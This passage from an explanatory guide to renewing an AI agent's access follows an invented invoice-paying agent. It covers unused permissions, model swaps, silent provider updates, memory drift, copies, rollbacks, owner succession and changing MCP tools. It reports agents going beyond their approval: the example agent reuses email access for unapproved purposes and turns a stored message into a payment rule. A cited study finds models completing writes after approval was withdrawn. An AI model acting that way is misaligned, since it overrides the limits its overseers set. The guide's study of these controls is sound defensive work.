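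AWS also calls for people to review the findings, and warns that automated analysis alone produces findings that nobody acts on. Software can show that an agent has not used a permission, but AWS leaves it to a person to judge whether upcoming work will require it. The reviewer should also check whether the agent's access still matches its current role in the business.

Whether a permission counts as "unused" also depends on the period checked. AWS lets customers choose this period when they set up an analyzer, so the same permission can count as used over 180 days but unused over 90. In Security Hub, which gathers security findings in one place, the period is always 90 days, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*. A permission needed only for year-end work would appear unused for most of the year. A reviewer should compare the period with how often the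 work is done before drawing any conclusion from a lack of recorded use.

Logs can lack detail too. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the analysis covers permissions for every service as a whole, but it covers individual actions only where AWS supports them. If deleting files were an unsupported action, a reviewer might see that an agent used a storage service but not whether it deleted files there. Even with a complete log of what the agent did, the reviewer would still have to work out why.

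A log still helps Ruiz decide where to spend her time. Removing a permission with many entries may interrupt current work, and if a permission has none, she has reason to ask what it is for. If there are only a few entries, she can read them all.

### The invoice agent after 90 days

Suppose that the wholesaler's log contains the following counts for the first 90 days. They are as invented as the agent.

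| Permission | Uses | What Ruiz should find out |
|---|---:|---|
| Read invoices | 4,100 | Whether invoices will keep arriving |
| Read purchase orders | 3,800 | Whether the agent will keep matching them to invoices |
| Draft payments | 900 | Whether matched invoices still lead to payments |
| Release payments up to 5,000 euros | 12 | Why the agent released these payments itself |
| Edit supplier bank details | 0 | Whether the records project is still open |
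| Send email outside the company | 40 | What the emails were for |

Ruiz can deal with the first three permissions quickly. The company still receives invoices, matches them to orders and pays them, so the agent still needs all three. She bases this on her knowledge of the business, and the counts are consistent with it. If the company had decided to hand invoice matching to an outside firm next week, the agent would need none of them, despite its 4,100 reads. The counts also describe how the agent has run so far, so they are a weaker guide if the agent has changed.

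If finance staff released the other 888 payments, they could probably have released the agent's 12 as well, which comes to about one more a week. The agent would then only need to draft payments, and its permission to release them would be a convenience. Ruiz should read the entries for those 12 payments before deciding. The agent may have released several of them on Sundays to meet a deadline when nobody was at work. If such deadlines will recur and nobody can cover them, the agent does need to release payments, though possibly only on weekends and below a limit much lower than 5,000 euros.

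The log may show zero for bank details because the project finished, because it fell behind before reaching the corrections, or because clerks entered them by hand. The log doesn't show which, so Ruiz asks the project's manager. If the manager confirms that the company finished moving its records on day 70 and that clerks made the few corrections themselves, no remaining work requires the permission. If the project had overrun, the agent might still need it, but only for the suppliers whose details were outstanding and only until the new completion date.

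In 31 of the 40 emails, the agent asked suppliers to confirm their account numbers, and that work ended with the project. In the other nine, it asked about invoices that did not match their purchase orders. Those questions may have been useful, but the approval form gave the agent email access only for updating the records. The agent found another use for the permission, but that does not make the new use part of its job.

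If Ruiz wants the agent to keep asking suppliers about mismatched invoices, she has to add that task to its stated purpose and justify the access on that basis. The agent would only need to email the supplier that sent the invoice, so the new purpose would not justify letting it email any address outside the company.

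## Whether it is still the same agent

Suppose the wholesaler's IT team moved the agent to a newer model on day 60, and nobody told Marta Ruiz. The agent kept its account, its six permissions and its hourly token refreshes, and the log covers all 90 days of work under one name. Before she renews anything on day 90, she needs to know whether it is still the agent the company approved on day 0.

### Three senses of "the same agent"

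An agent can be the same in three senses: it uses the same account or key, it runs the same software and model, or it behaves as it did when somebody approved it. It can be the same in one sense and different in the others.

A valid credential usually shows only that the account is the same. When the invoice agent refreshes its token on day 61, the server does not check which model is running. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for the accounts of long-lived agents, states that its records can show that events before and after a move to new software belong to one account, but not whether the agent's memory, model and behaviour still make up "the same mind".

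Some credentials cover more than the account and may include a hash of the model, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. But *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the same model can behave differently with different instructions or a different history. An agent can pass every cryptographic check even if it no longer does what the person it acts for intended.

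Familiar behaviour does not prove that an agent has authority either. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) proves this by considering a system that passes a behavioural test of identity. The system is left unchanged, except that it now claims to be the earlier agent's successor, using credentials that nobody authorised. It still passes, because nothing the test measures has changed, but its claim is invalid. For example, a stolen copy of the invoice agent might match purchase orders perfectly without having the authority to do so.

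Ruiz therefore needs separate evidence for each sense. She can use the account to identify which grant the agent is using, and the software and behaviour to check whether the reasons for approving it still apply. *Governable Individuals* (2026), which discusses robots that keep learning, notes that a registered name can outlast the system it named. Under ordinary delegation, permissions are fixed at the start, and gaining new abilities never triggers a new authorisation.

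### The transition envelope

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, use "authorization continuity" for the question of when a grant remains valid after an agent changes. They treat the grant as applying to the model and its harness together, because the instructions, memory and tools also affect what the agent does. They also track the agent's working context, including the stage of the task and the safeguards around the agent.

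In their proposal, each grant comes with a transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change after which the grant stays valid. A monitor outside the agent's control labels each change by kind as it happens. Before each action that needs the grant, the monitor checks that every label recorded since approval is in the envelope. A single change outside the envelope suspends the grant, and reversing that change does not lift the suspension, because the original change is still in the history.

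Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six classes:

| Class | Example | Why the approval may be out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The agent switches to another model | Something different now chooses its actions |
| Capability | The agent gains network access | It may be able to do things it could not do before |
| Delegation | The agent hands part of its task to a new subagent | A program that nobody evaluated may use its access |
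| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting messages to sending them | Its next action may be harder to undo |
| Trust context | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | An outsider may now influence its decisions |
| Enforcement | Someone changes the rules for approving its actions | A safeguard that justified the grant may be weaker |

The classes overlap. For example, an instruction that the agent copies from a web page into its memory changes both its control state and its trust context. A change of phase is easy to miss because the software may stay the same. A coding agent that finishes testing and starts publishing its work can keep the same model, instructions and tools, so comparing its files would show no difference.

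The monitor can suspend a grant even if the agent's permissions have not grown. Suppose an envelope allows model updates from only one provider, and the company switches to another. The new model has the same permissions and payment limit, but it is not the model the company agreed to trust with them. Entering a supplier's correct account number takes the same permission as entering a fraudster's, so limiting permissions cannot replace judging how the agent will use them. The ceiling is a separate safeguard that limits the damage if that judgment is wrong.

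Zhang and Zhang do not want a new approval request after every model or prompt update. If the envelope covers a routine correction to the harness, the agent can continue. After other changes, the monitor might reduce the agent's active permissions or ask for a new grant.

Their paper presents a formal model and proves results about it under stated assumptions. It reports no deployment and no measurements of how often grants go stale in this way. They suggest that a first study should replay tasks while changing the agent in controlled ways, then count how often harmless changes suspend a grant and how often users have to approve access again. Those counts would help show whether a working envelope is worth the interruptions.

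### Agents that change every day

One objection is that agents change all the time. They add to their memories, their developers fix bugs, and model providers release new versions. If any change made an agent a different agent, no grant would last. Suppose the invoice agent saves something to memory every day, and each new approval takes half an hour of Ruiz's time, which costs 40 euros. Approvals over a 90-day term would then cost 3,600 euros, and almost all of them would be for changes that did not matter.

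*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares several rules on 32 prepared cases, of which 14 should be allowed and 18 refused. A rule that ended the grant whenever the software changed at all refused all 32, while a rule that accepted anything during a live session allowed all 32. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and simplified the rules themselves, so the results illustrate the errors each rule makes but not how common those errors are in practice.

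*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) goes further than the objection and argues that replacing the model need not interrupt an agent's authorised lineage, as long as its lasting records and authority continue. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is much stricter. It would suspend an affected agent as soon as the provider releases a new model version, discard the record of the agent's normal behaviour, and reinstate the agent only after fresh validation. It allows no exceptions for agents in its top two tiers.

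These positions are less opposed than they look. The first is about whether the new version can continue the old agent's history and account, which doesn't require all models to be equally good. The second is about whether test results from the old model still apply. The wholesaler could reasonably let the agent keep its account and records after day 60 but require new tests before it released another payment.

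The envelope answers the objection because the company lists in advance which changes leave the agent's grant in force. The invoice agent could learn a supplier's new telephone number and keep its grant, but a change of model would suspend it. If the company forgets to list a harmless change, the agent stops unnecessarily, but somebody will notice. A vague entry such as "software updates" is more dangerous because it could cover almost any change.

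Even a carefully written envelope can allow a dangerous combination of changes. In Zhang and Zhang's example, an agent adds a permitted software component and then makes a permitted edit to its settings, and together these open a network connection. They call this "compositional drift" and consider it the main problem their model leaves open. The monitor also has to be notified when the harness reloads its settings. Otherwise, it will keep applying its rules as if the agent had not changed.

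### Silent model updates

The model provider can cause this problem without changing anything at the company that uses the agent. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied changes that affect an AI system's behavior but that its provider does not properly disclose. They checked the public documents and services of nine companies that offer their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list showing which versions their aliases (general model names) currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in its safety evaluations.

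An alias can stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's public release notes list ten releases under the name `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months. If a company's agent uses such an alias, its model may change without anyone at the company changing a setting. Using a dated version avoids this problem, and the grant can name that version.

Even a dated model version may not keep constant everything that affects the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 responses. Each response came with a code that, according to OpenAI, identifies the configuration that produced it. Four of the six names were dated versions, and each of these returned between 37 and 163 different codes. The code may also reflect changes to servers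 and other software, and OpenAI does not publish its exact meaning, so a new code does not necessarily mean that the model changed. The code is useless as a signal for suspending a grant, because it changes so often that the agent would hardly ever be able to work.

Some updates change a model's behaviour but not its name. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that in April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with users. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout. Someone who compared an agent's behaviour only at the start and end of a 90-day grant could have missed the episode.

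Companies can test for hidden changes, but every test has drawbacks and can be wrong. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test, which can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of further training by using the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. However, only 23 percent of the services its researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary data. A test this sensitive may also flag changes that make no difference to invoices.

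*AgentProv* (2026) uses a comparison closer to an agent's work. It records which tools a model chooses in a series of situations and compares those choices with those of a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to be. The test distinguished the genuine model changes in its evaluation, but it requires a trusted copy, and the paper does not claim that the test proves identity. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a provider who recognises the test questions could adjust a new model to answer them as the old one did.

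Stronger proof requires the provider's help. A provider could run the model on protected hardware that signs a statement of exactly which model and settings produced each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis think this would reveal even deliberate concealment if the hardware were set up honestly, but the necessary systems do not yet exist at commercial scale. A simpler form of identification is already available in places. Replicate, which hosts models, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents, so customers can check that they are using the same deployment as before.

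Without proof of this kind, companies depend on providers to report changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks model developers to announce material changes, and the organisations that run agents to confirm their credentials again when a model changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest more specific rules, requiring a full re-evaluation after a large change in a model's abilities, updated documentation after a measurable drift in its behaviour, and a logged disclosure after a change to a component such as the system prompt. A company could base its envelope on these reports, suspending the agent if providers report a large change in abilities and testing it if they report drift.

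### Ninety days of memory

An agent's memory can change its behaviour while the model stays the same. Suppose a supplier emails on day 12 to say that one repeat delivery has no purchase order, and the agent saves the message. By day 50, the agent has summarised the message as a rule that the supplier's invoices do not need purchase orders. It now pays invoices it would have held back on day 0, although nobody has changed its model or permissions.

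In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) review research on agents that learn from their own work and find this pattern in many forms. Harmless information can become unsafe when an agent uses it more widely than its source justified. They distinguish permission to store information from permission to let it influence later decisions. The supplier's email was worth keeping as a record of one delivery, but it gave the agent no authority to change the payment rules.

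Zhang and Zhang similarly care more about whether a change to the stored data can influence an action under the grant than about whether the data has changed. The wholesaler's envelope could therefore allow new facts about suppliers but exclude new rules about when to pay them. This distinction is useful but imperfect, because a false fact, such as a false supplier account number, can redirect a payment as effectively as a bad rule. For facts like this, the company would also need to record where the agent got them and who confirmed them.

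Small changes are also easy to accept one at a time. If the company compares the agent's memory only with the previous day's version, it may never notice how far the agent has moved from its original instructions. At renewal, it is more useful to compare the memory on day 90 with the version from day 0.

Deleting a bad entry may not be enough to repair the agent. If Ruiz deletes the email from day 12, the rule the agent derived from it will remain. Chen and colleagues found little evidence about how well such repairs work, especially after an agent resumes learning. The wholesaler could erase all the agent's memory at every renewal, but that would remove useful corrections along with the bad rules.

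### When the agent is copied

Copies of an agent have the same software and perhaps the same memories and credentials. *AI Identity* notes that hundreds of copies can run at once under a single identity. The hard part is deciding what authority each copy has.

Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to 100 units. It produces two modified successors, and each passes a check that it has changed only in permitted ways. If each also receives the original grant, together they can spend 200 units. If the permissions are instead split carelessly, one successor might be able to read confidential data and the other to contact outsiders, so together they could send out information that nobody authorised them to share.

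The wholesaler's limit of 5,000 euros applies to each payment, so a second copy of the agent would not break it. But two copies could release twice as many payments. If the company also set a daily total of 20,000 euros and each copy kept its own count, they could release 40,000 euros a day. To prevent this, the payment system would have to keep one count for both.

Zhu and Wang treat copying an agent as dividing its authority. The original agent stops, and its copies share whatever remains of its budget. If the original has already spent 25 of 100 units, the copies can have at most 75 between them. If the company later revokes the original grant, every copy that depends on it loses its authority, even if the copy was offline at the time and tries to act later. After that, a copy has authority only if someone outside the old grant gives it an independent new one.

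Their prototype also prevents two active copies from holding the same permission, which would be too strict for a company that wants several identical agents to pay invoices at once. Their general model allows this by counting how many agents may hold each permission. In either version, the envelope alone is not enough. A rule that checked each successor separately got 29 of the 32 prepared cases right, and one of the three it missed was the case where two copies each inherited the full grant. Zhang and Zhang leave authority across generations and groups of agents as an open problem.

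### Replacement and rollback

When a company replaces an agent, the old and new versions may briefly run together. If the company activates the new version first and a crash prevents it from stopping the old one, both can make payments. Zhu and Wang avoid this by testing the new version while it has no authority, then stopping the old version and activating the new one in a single database transaction. They deliberately crashed their prototype at 16 points during the change. It recovered with exactly one version active every time, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in 4.

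Approval for the new version must also come from outside the agent. An agent that could certify its own replacement could approve any change, so Zhu and Wang require evidence from a party that the agent's proposer does not control. Their prototype checks that the two parties are listed separately, but not that the evidence is sound.

Zhu and Wang treat an agent restored by a rollback as a new agent that needs fresh authorization, even though the company has already approved its software. The software may be identical, but since it was last in use the agent may have spent most of its budget, or the company may have revoked its authority because of something that happened. In one test, an agent used 90 of its 100 units and its successor could use only the remaining 10, and the same rule applies to a rollback.

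The restored agent may also differ from the one that was approved. If the wholesaler went back to the old model on day 75 but left the memory alone, the old model would be using notes that the new one had written since day 60, a combination nobody would have tested. If the company restored the old memory as well, the agent might not remember invoices it had paid since that memory was saved and could try to pay them again. The previous approval is evidence that the old software works and may make a new approval quicker, but someone still has to check the agent in its current situation.

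Zhu and Wang's prototype handled all 32 of their cases as intended, and they also tried the approach with two public projects for self-modifying agents. Neither was a production deployment. The approach also assumes that every protected action passes through the system that checks the grant, so a company whose agent can reach its bank by another route would not get these protections.

### The invoice agent's new model

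The wholesaler's agent still has the same account, which is the only way Ruiz can immediately confirm that it is the same agent. She should still ask the IT team whether more than one copy uses that account. The agent's software is different, because the model changed on day 60. She does not yet know whether its behaviour is different.

The approval form from day 0 did not say which changes would suspend the agent's permissions, so no rule required the IT team to stop the agent when the model changed. Ruiz can't fix that now, but she can separate the evidence from before and after the change. The first 60 days are evidence about the old model, and only the last 30 are evidence about the model whose access she is considering.

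Splitting the log may change how Ruiz reads it. Suppose that 3 of the 12 payments the agent released itself came in the first 60 days and 9 came in the last 30. The rate rose from one every 20 days to about one every 3 days. The new model may be more willing to release payments, or the company may have had more urgent deadlines in the last month. Ruiz has to compare the invoices to find out, which she would have had no reason to do if she had seen only the total of 12.

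She can also test the agent's behaviour directly. The IT team could give the new model 50 invoices from before day 60, with the payment system disconnected, and finance staff could compare its decisions with the known correct ones. The sample should include mismatched orders and suspicious requests to change bank details, since she would learn little from routine invoices about how the agent handles difficult ones.

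Passing would be encouraging but not conclusive. If the new model made a serious mistake on 2 percent of invoices, it would still have about a 36 percent chance of making none in a random sample of 50. The company would learn more from a larger test. Ideally, it would have run one before day 60, while the old model was still doing the work, and switched only after the new one passed.

If Ruiz is satisfied with the results, she should approve the agent as it now is instead of extending an approval given to the old model. The new form should name the exact model version and the current instructions, and include a short envelope:

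- The grant stays valid if the agent saves ordinary supplier contact details, or if the IT team fixes a bug and the agent passes the same test invoices again.
- The grant is suspended if anyone changes the model or provider, adds a second copy, restores an earlier version, or changes the rules about which payments need human approval.
- New payment rules and bank details in the agent's memory have no effect until a member of the finance team confirms them.

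The IT team also has to report these changes before making them, and the company should subscribe to the provider's notices about its model. An update could still happen without notice. Running the test invoices every month would give the company a chance to detect it before the next renewal.

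## Who answers for the agent now

The renewal request goes to Marta Ruiz because the approval form names her as the agent's owner. But suppose she moved to the purchasing department on day 45, Henrik Vos has run accounts payable since then, and nobody updated the form. Her move would explain why the IT team did not tell her about the new model on day 60. It would also make her a doubtful choice to decide on the renewal.

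### Four roles

An agent's access involves four roles, though in a small company one person may hold all four. The agent's owner answers for it, notices when it goes wrong and can stop it. The person the agent acts for supplies its authority. For a calendar assistant, this is the user whose calendar it edits, and for the invoice agent, it is the finance director, on whose authority the company pays its bills. The owner of the data or system decides who may access it, as the head of accounting systems does for the supplier records. The approver decides whether to renew the agent's permissions. Ruiz has been acting as both the agent's owner and the approver.

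Products use these words differently. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, an "owner" is a technical administrator who manages an agent's settings and credentials. A "sponsor", whose role is closer to Ruiz's, answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to renew, extend or remove it. Every agent identity needs a sponsor at creation, but an owner is optional and can be a software account. If a user creates an agent through an application and nobody names a sponsor, that user automatically becomes the sponsor.

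Each role fails in its own way when the person is no longer there:

| Role | The person leaves | The person changes job | The role belongs to a team mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the agent | Nobody notices its mistakes | Warnings reach someone who no longer sees its work | Everyone assumes a colleague is watching |
| Person it acts for | It keeps using the authority of someone who has none | It keeps access that only the old job justified | Nobody can tell whose limits apply to it |
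| Owner of the data or system | Nobody can explain which records are sensitive | The old owner may accept risks the new one would refuse | Whoever is on duty answers, perhaps without the authority to do so |
| Approver | The renewal stalls or goes to a substitute | The approver may sign for matters outside the new job | The record may not show who decided |

A job change within the company is easier to miss than a departure, because the company has no reason to close the person's account. It can also create a conflict of interest. Companies commonly separate ordering goods from paying for them, so that no one person can invent a supplier and send it money. If Ruiz moves to purchasing but still controls the payment agent, she is involved in both ordering and paying.

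A team mailbox still works after an employee resigns. Microsoft lets some kinds of group act as sponsors, which gives every member a sponsor's rights. Manish Acharya of Saviynt, which sells identity software, told SC Media that organisations usually skip the question of who is accountable for an agent because everyone wants to move fast. The article argues that agents should have designated humans responsible for them and should not simply "belong" to a department. Saviynt has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is sound for renewal decisions. A mailbox works well for renewal notices because several people will see them.

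### What products do when the owner is missing

According to Okta's *Certify AI agents*, an access review, which Okta calls a campaign, can cover either which people may use the app linked to an agent or which resources the agent itself can reach. Okta's *Create resource campaigns to certify apps with AI agents* explains who reviews people's access when a company chooses the resource owner as reviewer. The review goes first to the app's owner. If the app has no owner or the owner's account is deactivated, the review goes to the agent's owner, provided that only one agent is linked to the app. If the agent has no owner or that owner's account is also deactivated, the review goes to a fallback reviewer whom the company has chosen in advance.

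An order like this works when an owner resigns but can fail when an owner moves to another department. Ruiz's account stayed active when she moved to purchasing, so software that looks only for missing or deactivated owners would keep sending her the reviews.

The fallback reviewer may be unavailable as well. Okta's *Understand Disable self-review* describes a setting that stops people from reviewing their own access. If the fallback reviewer cannot take over such a review, Okta assigns it to whoever created the review campaign. If that person no longer exists in Okta or would be reviewing their own access, the campaign does not launch. Each reassignment is a sensible way to find a reviewer, but it can also give the decision to someone who knows less about the work.

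Okta requires the fallback reviewer to be a single user. For companies that want to alert a whole team, an Okta support article suggests creating a non-human account whose email address is a distribution list. Everyone on the list hears about the review, but Okta assigns it to the account. A company using this workaround should record which person made the decision.

In Microsoft's system, the usual successor is the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, unless a company sets up notifications, sponsorship passes to the manager without anyone being told. The agent keeps its permissions, and the manager does not know that they now supervise it. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how automatic this is, since it elsewhere lists the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to the workflow for people who move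 or leave. The consultancy Simform adds that the task needs a manager on record. If there is none, or nobody built the workflow, the agent can keep running under a former employee's name.

Ping Identity's *Agent Governance* lets a company assign one or more human custodians to each agent, by hand or by rules based on the agent's properties. Ping Identity says its product supports passing an agent to a new custodian when the current one moves within the organisation or leaves, which would cover Ruiz's case. A reviewer who lacks context can look at the agent's past activity or forward the review to somebody who knows more.

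That last option matters because a fallback reviewer may know nothing about the agent. Suppose the invoice agent's renewal goes to a security analyst. She can tell that permission to edit supplier bank details is dangerous, but not whether the records project has ended. Approving everything would renew the old permissions without checking whether the agent still needs them, and refusing everything might leave suppliers unpaid. She would help most by finding the right owner, and the company could let the agent continue its routine work for a few days while she looks. It should not let her approve another 90 days just because she was next in the queue.

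### Whether a new owner inherits the approval

Vos will take over the agent, but it is less clear whether he also takes over the approval from day 0. One answer is that he does, because the approval belonged to the company. Ruiz and the finance director gave it on the company's behalf, and like a lease signed by a manager, it does not end when the signer leaves the post. The company still has the same invoices to pay, and the form records why it wanted an agent to help. If approvals lapsed whenever somebody changed jobs, staff turnover would keep stopping agents that worked well.

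The opposite answer is that the approval rested on what one person knew. Ruiz knew the suppliers, could recognise a strange payment and had learned where the agent made mistakes. Much of this was not on the form. A successor without that knowledge cannot honestly vouch for the agent, so the company has to decide again.

Current products mostly transfer control of an agent and leave customers to decide who answers for it. According to Microsoft, when an administrator reassigns an agent in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, the new owner gets access to all the agent's components and the old owner loses access. This determines who can change or delete the agent, but it doesn't show that the new owner has assessed the agent's permissions. The old owner, who knew those permissions best, can no longer open the agent to explain them.

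Suppose Ruiz had resigned on day 45 and Vos had started on day 60. If the approval was personal to Ruiz, the agent should have stopped for the 15 days in between. According to a commentary in SC Media, shutting down every agent that a departing employee leaves behind may interrupt a critical process, while letting unknown agents run leaves a hidden risk. Treating the approval as the company's avoids the interruption, but nobody watches the agent during those 15 days.

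The resignation is easier to handle if the company separates the reasons for the approval from the conditions attached to it. Perhaps the finance director let the agent release payments only because Ruiz promised to read the list of released payments every Friday. The company should then suspend the agent's permission to release payments until somebody else takes over that check. The agent can keep matching invoices until day 90, because the company still needs that done after Ruiz leaves.

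A merger of departments complicates both answers. Suppose nobody leaves, but the wholesaler merges accounts payable with the team that pays employees' expenses, and puts Ruiz in charge of both. If the approval rested on her knowledge, it should survive because she is still there, but she knows little about expenses, and "read invoices" may now cover claims that reveal an employee's hotel stays or medical costs. If the approval belonged to the organisation, it isn't clear which part. The accounts-payable department no longer exists, and the expenses team may have capped its own agent at 500 euros, while the invoice agent may release 5,000. The new department shouldn't combine the two lists of permissions, because nobody approved one agent doing both jobs.

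Mergers can also break automatic succession. Lumos, another identity vendor, warns in its help pages that a step that transfers a person's duties to their manager will fail if the manager is leaving too, and advises choosing a fallback owner beforehand.

In both cases, an existing grant can reasonably continue until it expires if the reasons for it still hold and somebody has taken over responsibility for its conditions. But a renewal is a new promise about the next 90 days, and Ruiz can't make it on behalf of Vos. He may rely on what she wrote, and a good form will save him time, but he has to decide whether he agrees with her.

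### Who may approve

The agent should not approve its own renewal. Its own request is only weak evidence of need, and nobody can hold it to account afterwards. Ping Identity describes a rule that lets only human users submit access requests, so changes to an agent's access start with its custodian or with the company's provisioning rules. Its worked example for creating a review campaign is less careful. It lists an agent, AGT001 CrewAI, as the campaign's owner, although a separate field names the user who will do the review.

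A person who gains from the access but wouldn't bear the harm also makes a poor sole approver. In the earlier example, half an hour of checking cost 40 euros and prevented 80 euros of expected harm. If the harm would fall on another department's budget, the approver spends 40 euros and gets nothing back, so she has good reason to skip a check that would benefit the company. Oracle's *Working with Access Review Campaigns* advises against letting people certify their own access when it involves critical data or a potential personal benefit.

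Software does not easily detect this kind of interest. Okta's setting against self-review applies when the reviewer and the user under review are the same person. An agent's owner is not the agent, so a manager could still review an agent that does most of her work.

The owner usually knows the work best. A finance director who has never opened the agent's log is less likely than Vos to notice that the agent could do its job without releasing payments. An outsider's signature may also make a poor review look thorough, and every extra signature takes time from reviewers who may already be tired of approving things. These are reasons to ask the owner to prepare the renewal and explain it, but they don't justify leaving the owner as the only check on a permission that could harm somebody else.

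Most owners also have something to lose. Vos gains when the agent saves his team work, but he will have to answer for a payment to the wrong account. Vos alone can reasonably renew the agent's permission to read invoices. Before renewing its permission to release payments, the company should also ask the finance director, whose authority the agent uses. Before renewing any access to supplier records, it should also ask the head of accounting systems. They are better choices than a more senior manager picked at random because they would know things that Vos may not.

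### When an approval changes in the middle of a task

An agent may carry on even after the right person withdraws an approval. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied what five models do when their authority changes while they are working. The paper calls these events "owner changes". An owner is the service or party that keeps the authoritative record of a fact, such as an approval service that records permissions or a ticket service that tracks the latest version of a ticket, rather than a person like Ruiz. An owner change is an edit an owner makes to its own record, for example to withdraw an approval. Nobody replaces the owner, so the experiment does not measure what agents do after a responsible person leaves.

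Each model worked on 18 synthetic tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. Its instructions allowed that change only while the approval and the conditions it was given under still held. Partway through, an owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice along with the result of its preparatory step, or had a tool for checking the current status. Santos-Grueiro tested two different owner changes in each of these three setups, added runs in which the owner changed nothing, and repeated everything with a protected service that rechecked authority at the moment of the write. This made 16 experimental conditions and, across five models, 1,440 runs.

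The table counts the runs on the unprotected service in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorized change. There were 36 runs for each entry, but the Claude Fable 5 row excludes those in which the provider refused requests under its cyber-security rules.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
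| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Without a signal, every model went ahead in more than two-thirds of the runs, often because it didn't know about the change. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task did so without authorization. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Gemma in 13.

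A notice helped all five models, but it sometimes came too late. Qwen sent its final change together with the preparatory step in 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

The protected service applied no unauthorized changes, but this was guaranteed because it enforced the same rule that the study used to label them. It is still the safer design, since an approval can end after the agent last checks it. An agent can also still finish the work after a refusal. In 42 of each model's protected runs, there was an authorized way to finish after the change, such as completing a missing step. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of those runs and Qwen in 9.

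The tasks were artificial and each ran once per condition, so the counts don't show how often this happens at work. The same fault does occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for three agent products, 13 of them for one product. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change to something it depended on, such as a script that somebody rewrote after a user had approved running it.

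The wholesaler's payment system should therefore check the grant whenever the agent releases money, rather than rely on the agent to notice that somebody has withdrawn it. But this check would not have caught Ruiz's move, because the grant was still active on day 46. Santos-Grueiro uses "premise" to mean a fact that an approval depends on, and the service can check only the premises that somebody has declared. If the company wants the payment permission to depend on having an owner in accounts payable, it has to declare that premise and connect the check to a staff record.

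Santos-Grueiro also describes a mistake that the merged department could make. Suppose an approval for version 7 of a ticket is still live, but someone has withdrawn the approval for version 8. A careless check finds a live approval and the current version number, so it lets the agent change version 8, which no live approval covers. This error appeared only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed. But a company could make it on paper by attaching Ruiz's reasons from day 0 to Vos's name on day 90 and treating the result as a decision one of them had made.

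### The invoice agent after Ruiz's move

Ruiz should pass the renewal to Vos. She can still help, because she knows why the company set the limit at 5,000 euros and which suppliers confused the agent in its first weeks. But she left accounts payable before the model changed on day 60, so all her experience of supervising the agent is with the old model. Vos has seen how the new model works if he has been monitoring the agent.

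He should first find out whether anyone took over the Friday check. At least 9 of the 12 payments the agent released itself came after Ruiz moved. If nobody read those lists, the company let the agent release money for 45 days without the safeguard that had persuaded the finance director to allow it. Vos should review the payments with someone who did not depend on the agent to make them, and receive the results of the test invoices himself.

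If Vos is willing to answer for the agent, the new form should name him as owner and a colleague in accounts payable as his deputy, and list the team mailbox to receive a copy of every notice. He can approve the reading and drafting permissions. The finance director decides whether the agent may still release payments, and Vos or his deputy must agree to read the Friday list before that permission takes effect. The form should also state that if Vos moves, the staff system notifies his deputy and the finance director the same day, and the agent stops releasing payments until one of them has named a new owner who accepts the job.

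## What the tools and connected systems can now do

Henrik Vos has to decide on the same six permissions that Marta Ruiz approved on day 0. What the agent can do under each one depends on the code that runs when the agent calls the tool, the data that code can reach, and the other tools the agent can use alongside it. Any of these can change while the names of the permission and the tool stay the same.

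### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called an MCP server offers one or more tools. When the agent's software requests a list, the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a formal specification of its inputs. The model chooses a tool from these definitions and writes the inputs. The agent's software sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, which runs its own code and returns a result.

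Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that an ordinary tool call does not identify the code that should handle it. The server may run different code under the same name the day after the model reads the tool's definition.

The draft Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time. Under the July 2026 version, a server that offers change notices should send one to subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. A server can change the code behind a tool without changing the tool's definition, and this need not trigger a notice because the list stays the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that current clients do not alert users even when a definition changes, so users may miss it.

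### How the same name can cover new access

The simplest change is a new function in a tool. A file tool that could only read documents might gain an option to share them by public link. If the tool's own credentials allow sharing, the agent can use the option as soon as the provider adds it, even though nobody at the company has granted a new permission.

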